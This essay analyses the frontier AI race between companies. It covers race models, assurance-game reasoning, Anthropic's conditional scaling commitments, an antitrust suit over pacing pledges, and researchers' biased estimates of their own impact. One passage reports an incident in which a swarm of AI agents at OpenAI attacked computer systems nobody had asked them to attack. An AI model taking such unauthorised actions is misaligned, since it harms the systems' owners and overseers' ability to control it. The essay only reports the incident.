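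*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled this kind of race before any of these three companies existed. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0, which means certain disaster, and 1, which means no risk. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the world's survival then depends on the winner's safety level. Teams also have a level of "enmity", *e*, which measures how much they mind a rival winning safely. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster.

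Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, which is worth just under *s* − 0.2. To remove the temptation, the leader has to keep *s* − 0.2 at or below *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* can be at most 0.2/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that limits the leader's safety to 0.2, which makes disaster at least 80 per cent likely. At half that enmity the limit is 0.4, and once *e* falls to 0.2 the leader can be completely safe without tempting the follower to overtake.

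In the full model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about everyone's capabilities, including their own. Their model has one winner, no regulators and no agreements, and safety methods don't spread between teams, so it leaves out everything that Amodei is counting on. But teams in the model do choose how careful to be under pressure. Someone who founds a company because they distrust the leader adds both a team and some enmity, and they can't assume that they will be as careful near the front as they were when they set out.

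### The most careful of N companies

Suppose the leaders of a company adopt the maxim "race if you believe you are more careful than your rivals", in order to make a catastrophe less likely by putting a careful company in front. If everyone with that belief acted on it, they would all race, and the fastest would win. The fastest company need not be the careful one, and since care usually takes time, it probably would not be. So the maxim seems to fail in conception, because if everyone followed it, there would be no particular reason to expect a careful winner.

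If *N* companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one of them is right, so the belief is right at most one time in *N*, or 20 per cent of the time with five companies. This makes the belief a bad guide to who should race. A particular company's chance of being right need not be 20 per cent, however, since one may have excellent evidence while the other four are fooling themselves.

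A company could make the weaker claim that it is more careful than its least careful rival. Four companies out of five can be right about that, so the rule would allow all four to race. It would exclude only a company that knows it is the most reckless, and there may never have been such a company.

The founders may also mean different things by "careful". One may worry most about losing control of AI, another about authoritarian governments, and a third about a rival imposing its values on everyone. Each could then be the most careful by their own standard, and the one-in-*N* point wouldn't apply. They would still race, because a company that fears dictators will not stand aside for one whose main achievement is avoiding political bias.

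One could reasonably reply that some company may really be more careful than the others, and that it shouldn't have to doubt this or pretend otherwise just because its competitors overrate themselves. But then the company's case rests on evidence, and it matters whether that evidence would convince a rival.

Good intentions wouldn't show that a company is the careful actor, and neither would a published safety policy, since several companies have one. Sacrifices are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't, and that it isn't always clear how much choice the company had. Outside inspection is better evidence than sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic will give independent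 evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, and that Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. If one team of evaluators worked inside both companies, each company might believe what the team reported about the other.

The public record so far doesn't reflect well on any AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei discussed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is good advice, but it fits poorly with the belief that one's own company is the careful exception.

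A company that asks for evidence about who is most careful must also accept evidence that favours a competitor. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. Suppose every company followed the rule "race if evidence we all accept shows that we are the most careful, and otherwise help the company that is". Only one company would race, so the rule easily passes Kant's test. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept competing, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would persuade either to stop racing and help the other.

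### Two companies with the same fears

In this invented example, two companies sincerely want to avoid catastrophe, and each thinks it is the safer one. The table gives company A's estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5% | 30% |
| A races | 15% | 25% |

The rival has the same table with the names swapped. A thinks the risk is 15 per cent if A races alone and the rival thinks it is 30, so at least one of them is wrong. But each company can tell what it prefers without settling that. A would rather hold back (5 per cent) than race (15) if the rival holds back, but would rather race too (25) than let the rival race alone (30).

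With these numbers, the AI race is an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. People often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A commercial prize could turn it into one. If A valued winning alone as much as avoiding 12 percentage points of risk, it would see racing alone as equivalent to a 3 per cent risk. That is better than the 5 per cent risk from mutual restraint, so A would race even against a rival that had stopped. A company that says it is racing only out of fear is therefore also saying that it is in an assurance game, and one would expect it to seek assurance that its rivals will hold back if it does.

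What A should do depends on the probability *p* that the rival will hold back. If A holds back, the average risk is 5*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 25*p*, per cent. If A races, it is 15*p* + 25(1 − *p*), or 25 − 10*p*, per cent. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one third. If A has no idea what the rival will do and assumes even odds, the risk is 17.5 per cent if A holds back and 20 per cent if it races. On these figures, racing is justified only if A is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will race.

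More rivals make restraint harder. If A has five rivals who decide independently, each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, and one racer is enough to make the others' restraint useless, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That is just under the threshold, even though A trusts each rival quite a lot.

The example also assumes that joining a race makes it safer. A races against a racing rival only because doing so lowers the risk from 30 to 25 per cent. If competition hurried both companies enough to raise the risk to 32 per cent, A would do better to hold back whatever the rival did, and being the careful actor would no longer justify racing. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks Anthropic has reduced the overall risk anyway. Most of the dispute about Anthropic is over those few percentage points of risk, which nobody has a way to measure.

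### What Roemer and Regan would recommend

The economist John Roemer calls his theory of cooperation Kantian optimisation, and sets it out most fully in *How We Cooperate* (2019). Roemer's players choose the action they would most like everyone to take, whereas ordinary players in a game choose what is best for them given what the others do. In the table, A would compare the 5 per cent risk if both companies hold back with the 25 per cent risk if both race, and so would hold back. A doesn't need to estimate *p*, because it doesn't consider the cases in which the two companies act differently.

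Roemer's players have the same preferences as anyone else and differ only in how they decide. When an action comes in degrees, one version of his theory has each player ask whether they would like everyone to do more or less of it by the same proportion. By this standard, a company is going too fast if it would like every developer, itself included, to slow to 80 per cent of their present speed. Amodei's essays imply that this is true of Anthropic. He could answer that Anthropic slowing down wouldn't make the others slow down. Roemer would think this relevant, because he regards trust as one of the conditions for this kind of cooperation. Without trust, A may hold back while its rival races and get 30 per cent, the worst result in the table.

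Donald Regan recommends a more flexible principle in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Each person should cooperate with whoever else is willing, and together they should do whatever is best given how those who aren't cooperating behave. Under this principle, both companies hold back if the rival is willing to cooperate, and A races if it isn't. A therefore has to find out whether its rival is willing before it can apply the principle, and until then the one-third threshold is the best it can do.

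Suppose there are three AI companies, two careful and one reckless, and nothing will stop the reckless one. On the careful-actor argument as companies normally use it, each careful company should race both of the others. Under Regan's principle, the two careful companies should act as a team, perhaps by sharing safety research, or by having one of them stop and lend its staff and computers to the other. They would have no reason to race each other. So even if racing against a reckless company is justified, it doesn't follow that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may race one another, unless each thinks the other two are reckless.

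### Slowing down if the others do

Conditional restraint, or "slow if the others do", fits an assurance game much better than racing or stopping alone. Everyone can follow it and can will that the others follow it too. Its weakness, as with disarmament, is that everyone can follow the rule while waiting forever for the others to slow down first. In the table, both companies racing and both holding back are equally consistent with the rule, and much depends on how a company interprets "if".

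Anthropic rewrote its safety policy along these lines in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. In the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were previously Anthropic's own unilateral commitments.

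Anthropic's explanation reverses the careful-actor argument. It says that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In February it also gave some practical reasons: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments were moving slowly, and the research organisation RAND considered the strongest security standard Anthropic might need "currently not possible". Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy.

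The promises that remain unconditional are mostly about effort and openness. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular reports on the risks of its models, let outsiders review those reports once the models are capable enough, and not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

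An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with models that capable can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

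These promises don't cover the case people worry about most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the promise about competitors with strong safety measures. It has therefore promised no delay in this case, though it says it would also strongly consider a pause in circumstances the promises don't cover. If every company adopted the same appendix and none could show that its models were safe, no company would be committed to delaying.

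The burden of proof also differs from the one in the table, where holding back was better once the rival was more than one-third likely to do the same. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence". If that meant being 90 per cent sure that the rival would hold back, a company that was only 80 per cent sure would race and accept an average risk of 17 per cent when it could have had 10. The numbers are invented, and a company could defend a higher threshold by arguing that lost ground is hard to recover. But it should at least make that argument, because demanding near-certainty before slowing down guards more against slowing down alone than against racing unnecessarily.

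Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer to slow down is serious, followed by hard negotiation for an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Both rules are conditional, but Lifland's default is for a company to stop until it learns that the other side won't, whereas Amodei's is for it to keep going, at a slower pace, while it tries to get everyone to agree. Pausing first would give a suspicious rival more reason to trust the offer, but would do more harm to whoever paused if the rival took advantage.

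### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

In his first pacing essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would unilaterally accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

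The middle step has a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a deal to improve products more slowly looks very much like one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed about pacing but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably.

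Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and had made the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent. Vanderpool notes that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

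A company's conditional pledge to slow down can reassure rivals only if they hear it, and it is most credible when made in public, because breaking it would then be embarrassing. But if one company publicly says "we will slow down if you do" and another publicly replies "so will we", an antitrust lawyer would look for that kind of exchange as evidence of an agreement. Each company remains free to slow down alone for its own reasons, but in an assurance game it is afraid to do so unless it expects its rivals to slow down too.

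The plaintiffs have a nearly Kantian point, though. If the law let competitors in any industry agree to hold back their products whenever they said it was for safety, cartels would say so at once, and the claim would soon lose its credibility. An exemption needs a condition that a cartel would not accept, such as an outside body that decides what counts as safety and can see what the companies are doing. The plaintiffs say they don't mind the companies asking Congress or regulators for rules, or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer objects to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies, and many people who want a slowdown would agree with him.

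The call for a slowdown is harder to believe because it comes from the company in front. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A freeze usually suits the leader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same suspicion from the government in October. A proposal in which the leader gave up some of its lead would be easier to believe.

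The lack of a waiver may matter less than the argument over it suggests. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection. Altman's reply, whether or not it was legally wise, also made the lack of a waiver less important, because a company that says it needn't wait for the law can't later blame the law for not starting.

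*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House near the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It was not an agreement to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that had promised to slow down if the others did could sign the accord and be no closer to slowing down.

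### Telling a pledge from an excuse

A company can say "We would stop if the others did" for years without having to act on it, as long as the others show no sign of stopping. A company that means it should be trying to get the others to stop too, and Anthropic does fairly well at this. It has asked for a waiver, proposed legislation that would bind it along with everyone else, and invited in evaluators who could give rivals the assurance they lack. A sceptic once suggested that AI companies would be lobbying for joint restraint if they really wanted it, but found no sign that they were. That criticism is now out of date for at least some of them.

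A sincere company should also be willing to take small steps alone, since somebody has to go first and small steps sacrifice little. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In his model, postponing the training run delays full automation by two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

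Those concessions are small, and investors don't seem to have thought they would do Anthropic much harm, since its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. That could make the concessions weaker evidence of sincerity, but a first step in an assurance game only has to make the other side more confident. A rival that sees Anthropic keep to a 14-day wait for several models has some reason to believe it would keep to a 60-day one.

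The vaguest part of a pledge to slow down is usually the condition that triggers it. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a "significant lead" and whether the evidence about competitors is "strong", and it says it will often have to use its best judgement. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what would persuade it. A company could keep such a pledge and never slow down. This would be harder if the company named the evidence in advance, such as a particular finding by the evaluators or a rival's acceptance of the same inspections, and let someone else decide whether that evidence existed.

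Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and devote itself to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader of his essay asked under what conditions this would happen, and whether investors would simply replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. The reader understood that investors couldn't fire Amodei by themselves, because in late 2024 a trust with no financial stake controlled three of the five board seats. But the reader also understood that a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Amodei says that "we" would stop, but stopping may also require the consent of people who bought those shares expecting the company to win.

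## Whether people can trust their own estimates of the good they do

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely is only useful if someone there can reach that belief. Most of the people who might reach it would lose a lot of money if Anthropic stopped. A researcher with a job offer has a smaller version of the same problem. Whether joining does any good can depend on speeding up AI development by a few days, which nobody can measure, and the person making the estimate usually wants the job.

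Even someone who cares only about consequences may have reason to follow a rule instead of their own estimate. The best-known version of this argument in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to think they are acting for others' good, while other evolved tendencies turn their actions to their own advantage. The day before, he had described revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt people in power, replace them, and become corrupt too. They didn't plan this, but their ancestors benefited from behaving the same way.

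Yudkowsky applies this to thought experiments in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. He grants that a mind that power couldn't corrupt might be right to kill, but he won't say the same of himself, because humans can feel certain without good reason. In a forum rerun of the essay, a reader compared a tribe that forbids cheating to seize power even when the tribe would benefit with one that allows it in such cases. The reader thought the first tribe would do better, presumably because everyone who wants power thinks the tribe would benefit.

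The argument gives less guidance than it seems to, because people use the same unreliable brain to choose which rule to follow. Someone who dislikes big companies, or doesn't want to move to San Francisco, could be just as biased towards a rule against joining an AI company.

### Two studies of self-interest and judgement

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before they negotiated, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs guessed much higher than the defendants, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, their guesses were much closer and 6 per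 cent of pairs failed to settle.

People also seem to notice this sort of bias more easily in others. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 American medical residents about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one per cent said these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

Neither study involved people judging whether their employer might destroy the world, so we can't infer from the figures how far off an AI researcher's estimate is likely to be. But the lawsuit experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to write down what one thinks of a company before it makes an offer. This would be less helpful to people who have spent years hoping to work there.

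### Saunders and the Manhattan Project

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, and Ngo names him among the safety-minded researchers who joined the WebGPT project. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s. He thinks many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, would have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from threatening the world with an atomic bomb. He might have joined too, and then watched the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing he was partly responsible.

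Saunders hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, so anyone who had joined only to beat Hitler no longer had that reason to stay. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some told themselves that the bomb would save American lives, and others worried about their careers. They may have been right to join, but few stopped to ask whether their reason for joining still applied.

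Saunders proposes eight principles for people in this position. He chose them to limit the damage if the person following them is wrong, and he describes them as closer to rule consequentialism than to judging each act by its results.

Two of them concern any decision that risks a disaster. The people making it should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least involve someone without a conflict of interest. They also shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Four more apply to races. A racer should write down in advance when they would stop, find out how close their rivals really are, weigh a rival's victory against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy. The last two are to avoid giving power to people who can't be held accountable, and to notice when one can no longer follow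 one's own principles. Saunders thinks the safest default then is to leave.

He also suggests a margin for error, under which benefits ten times the costs might justify imposing a risk, but benefits 1.1 times the costs wouldn't. Suppose a researcher unconsciously doubles the good a job would do and halves the harm. A job that does equal amounts of good and harm would then seem to do four times as much good as harm, and a tenfold margin would still rule it out. But the margin would also rule out a job accurately estimated to remove 0.3 percentage points of risk and add only 0.1, which is a lot to give up.

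Saunders accepts this drawback because he fears mistaken action more than mistaken inaction when a failure can't be undone. This reasoning makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, since it can usually wait. It makes less sense for a safety researcher whose refusal might allow a catastrophe that couldn't be undone either.

Saunders started thinking about the principles while OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The highest risk level, "Critical", included systems that could help someone create a new biological threat capable of killing millions. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to. He could, as almost anyone could, which is why a company needs to settle the question before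 it has a finished product and a rival about to launch. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the top two risk levels until OpenAI had reduced the risk, and OpenAI made one. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety group that advised on whether a system was safe enough.

### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

Ngo makes a similar accusation against much of the alignment field. In *What just happened?*, he argues that there are so many ways the future could go, and so many ways the past could have gone without a given person's work, that people can nearly always find a scenario in which they are helping. He argues that they then focus on the scenarios that suit them, and he thinks the most attractive options tend to come with money, prestige and access to power.

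His comparison with investors who plan to sell just before a bubble bursts, if anything, understates how hard it is for researchers to judge their own impact. An investor who sells too late learns of the mistake by losing money, but a researcher who speeds up AI more than they expected may get a promotion and can never observe what would have happened if they had stayed away.

Some of Ngo's evidence is about himself. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post criticising the field's attitude to AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would be safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo took this at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous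 sums for new chip factories, which would make far more computing power available. He now thinks he had flinched from the possibility that Altman wasn't sincere.

Ngo's evidence about other people is more mixed. Some safety researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to general intelligence than DeepMind's reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. All three leading companies then built language models and trained them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ngo considers significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could reasonably fear agents that learn everything by trial and error in a virtual world without fearing a chatbot that learns to give answers people like. Ngo has stronger evidence in Christiano's retrospective on human feedback, which didn't mention ChatGPT in its original version.

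One commenter thought Ngo relied too heavily on motivated reasoning when ordinary disagreement would explain as much. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the work of alignment has less reason to worry about making them more capable. Another commenter said that if researchers mainly wanted influence, it was surprising that Christiano and Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory. Ngo replied that people mostly go somewhere prestigious and then do what their colleagues approve of. After a few years, he said, they have less to gain by staying. This could be true, but if the theory is compatible with both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

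### The exchange with Lukas

Ngo had an unusually productive argument about this with a commenter called Lukas. Lukas began by saying that the size of the harm the field had done ought to matter if Ngo wanted to use it to discredit the field's whole approach. The people Ngo was criticising mostly agreed that speeding up AI was bad in itself, but thought other benefits could outweigh it. To show that they had failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to compare the harm with those benefits.

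Ngo answered that he was mainly objecting to the amount of rationalisation. The field moved from the hard parts of alignment to human feedback and then to larger models. Each step had a justification, but each justification relied on a longer chain of guesses than the last, and the people guessing had more to gain.

Lukas saw two ways to show that people were rationalising. Ngo could show that any clear-eyed assessment would have found more harm than good, which again requires estimating both. Or he could show that their arguments were so bad, or changed so much over time, that self-deception explained them better than an honest attempt to be right. Lukas wasn't yet convinced that this was true of Christiano's retrospective. Ngo agreed with the distinction and admitted that he couldn't do the assessment. He complained instead that people alluded to what would have happened without them but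 didn't spell it out, and that ChatGPT hadn't made them reconsider.

He then proposed the norm that when people justify themselves with counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, others should assume they are rationalising unless they have shown a lot of integrity. His test is whether one could be confident that the person would blow the whistle on their employer, or criticise their boss's research strategy if they thought it was harmful.

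Lukas agreed that such reasoning is hard and that rationalisation is "probably not rare", but didn't see a great alternative. He preferred a community in which people honestly try to work out the effects of their actions, even if they sometimes fool themselves, to one with norms strict enough to prevent such self-deception. He thought those norms would require too much conformity and rule out too many plans that might be good. Ngo replied that it was the field's job to find an alternative, or else to "go sit on a beach somewhere". Lukas still thought that the field did more good than harm, so things would be worse if everyone quit.

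Lukas has the stronger argument about estimates, because Ngo's own advice depends on them too. Someone who decides that safety researchers should stop what they are doing is also guessing what would happen if they did. But Ngo is right that some people deserve more trust than others when nobody can check their estimates. He warns against inferring integrity from large donations or veganism, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud. Standing up to powerful people when hardly anyone else does is better evidence of integrity, but people with the courage to do that can still be wrong about what their work will do.

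Fear of rationalisation might even support the marginal reasoning that Ngo distrusts. One commenter preferred standard, checkable methods, such as those of mainstream economics, to theories of correlated choice. The commenter was wary of virtue ethics because people disagree about what the virtues are and how to weigh them, but expected legalistic forms of deontology to be easier to check. Kant's version might be too, depending on how far Kant scholars agree about what it requires. The commenter compared this approach with that of the Calvinists, who read the Bible systematically and literally because they believed human nature was wholly corrupt.

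The commenter has a point, but a standard method helps people check the steps of an argument more than the numbers that go into it. Two economists could agree on every step in the earlier example about joining company A and still disagree about whether the researcher would bring superintelligence forward by two days or ten.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can do harm this way even if nobody in it is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how. Suppose ten people can each publish a dangerous technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. It only takes one of them to publish it, so the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking that publishing would do more good, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all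 ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 65 per cent that at least one of them publishes. With fifty people, it would be over 99 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by discussing the decision or taking a vote. If the ten publish only when at least six of them are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls from 65 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. People can also adjust their confidence when others disagree. Suppose the technique was equally likely to be good or harmful to publish, and each person judges correctly nine times out of ten. Someone who thinks it good should be 90 per cent confident, but should drop to 50 per cent if they learn that one other person disagrees, and to 10 per cent if two do.

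The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to hold back when one person's action is enough to do the harm. Founding another frontier company is a fairly clear case, and so was launching the first popular chatbot, since Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. The curse is a weaker reason to turn down a job. If ten people have offers and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting, on average one will wrongly accept, and one recruit does only a small part of the harm.

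The same arithmetic is a reason to go along with others when a single actor can block something good. Suppose ten companies have negotiated a worthwhile pause, and any of them can wreck it by pulling out. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the pause is a mistake, the pause has a 65 per cent chance of collapsing. A company with doubts should therefore be slow to act on them, even though that means continuing to hold back its own models.

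Deferring to a group can also silence the only person who is right. If a company is hiding a danger and each of ten employees has a 10 per cent chance of recognising that they should speak up, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will speak up, but if they wait for a majority to agree, almost certainly nobody will.

The calculation assumed that people's mistakes are independent, and Ngo argues that they aren't. If owning shares in the company pushes all ten employees towards the same mistake, a vote will just confirm it. Colleagues can catch one another's individual mistakes, but someone who doesn't own shares can more easily spot a bias they all have in common.

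### Credit for steps not taken

Kulveit doubts that people will stop rationalising while they are rewarded for it. He thinks unrewarded restraint, like his own group's, is hard to sustain. He says people usually come to believe that the rewarding option is harmless or even helpful, rather than deciding to help kill everyone for a lot of money. In his view, intelligent people just come up with cleverer justifications.

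A commenter who could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities replied that Kulveit had left out the main consideration, the commenter's wish not to die. The commenter argued that if people kept this in mind, turning down the money would hardly feel like a sacrifice. Kulveit thinks that he and perhaps tens of people he knows can reason this way sensibly, but that in many others fear of doom comes to dominate their thinking, which is unhealthy and bad for original research. He would rather change the incentives than rely on people to sacrifice themselves.

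Kulveit argued that Kokotajlo could win admiration for leaving OpenAI only because he had joined it. Ngo conceded that much of his own money and prestige came from OpenAI too, and said this should make readers more sceptical of his advice. He thought the main value of his and Kokotajlo's time there was learning to deal with people acting in bad faith. But neither had planned to learn this, and he believes most alignment people at OpenAI got worse at it. So Kokotajlo's example is a poor argument for joining, because people who remember him leaving and speaking out forget the many who stayed.

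Outsiders can't easily give people credit for refusing a job at an AI company because, as one commenter noted, they usually can't tell who turned one down and who couldn't have got one. Two others replied that in their own circles, working for an AI company already damages a person's reputation. Another commenter suggested that people who withhold a dangerous idea could publish a hash of it, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the idea but can later prove what they wrote. Someone who had considered doing this answered that showing the idea had been any good would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments.

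Another proposal was to blame people for harmful work instead of rewarding them for restraint. This should be easier, since a published paper or a released product leaves a record. But how much blame its creators deserve depends on how much sooner AI arrived because of their work, and the creators would give the same disputed answers to that question as before.

### Safeguards

Both Ngo and Saunders want people to say in advance what would change their minds. Ngo prefers individual statements to group ones, because members of a group can easily avoid responsibility for what the group said. Conditions are most useful when other people can check them. "I will leave if the company releases a model at its highest risk level" is better than "I will leave if I stop trusting the leadership". But Saunders left OpenAI largely because he had stopped trusting its leadership, and a list of checkable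 conditions might not have included that reason. His warning signs are a reasonable compromise. They include having information withheld, losing influence, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, all of which an employee could write down and review every few months.

Ngo also asks influential people to publish honest accounts of what they got right and wrong. Christiano has written one about human feedback. Ngo thinks the closest Irving has come is a post explaining why he joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving says in the post that the arguments for doing safety work at AI companies are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

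People who write retrospectives are still judging their own work, so a retrospective is valuable mostly because others can correct it. Ngo withdrew a claim about Amodei and reconsidered his view of the early research on human feedback after readers produced new facts. But publishing also makes people easier to attack. Christiano got a detailed and fairly harsh response, while others who may have done as much to speed up AI have written little that anyone could criticise.

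Financial independence helps in a different way, by making it easier to act on a conclusion one has already reached. Saunders had meant to leave OpenAI fairly quietly, but he lost his remaining trust in the company when he discovered that its exit agreements could cost departing employees millions of dollars in shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Carlsmith's plan to live as though his Anthropic shares might become worthless is a sensible precaution against that sort of pressure. Working elsewhere doesn't guarantee independence, because outside organisations may also depend on AI company money. One commenter expected Anthropic's wealth to fund much of the field, which would give those organisations reasons to soften their criticism of it.

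Other people's respect, like money, is a reward that distorts people's judgement. A co-leader of PauseAI's German branch, who had quit a job to campaign and had almost no money, admitted noticing, while writing a comment, a hope that Ngo would think their work was cool. Another commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI had.

Since nobody is free of such motives, it makes sense to get a second opinion from someone with different ones. Marks, who works at Anthropic, advises people considering a job at an AI company to discuss it with thoughtful people who don't work at one, because the company's staff may present evidence selectively or exaggerate how much good the job would do. A campaigner against the companies may be biased in the other direction, so it would be better to ask both an employee and a campaigner. The researcher could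 show both the same written estimate and ask which number they would change first.
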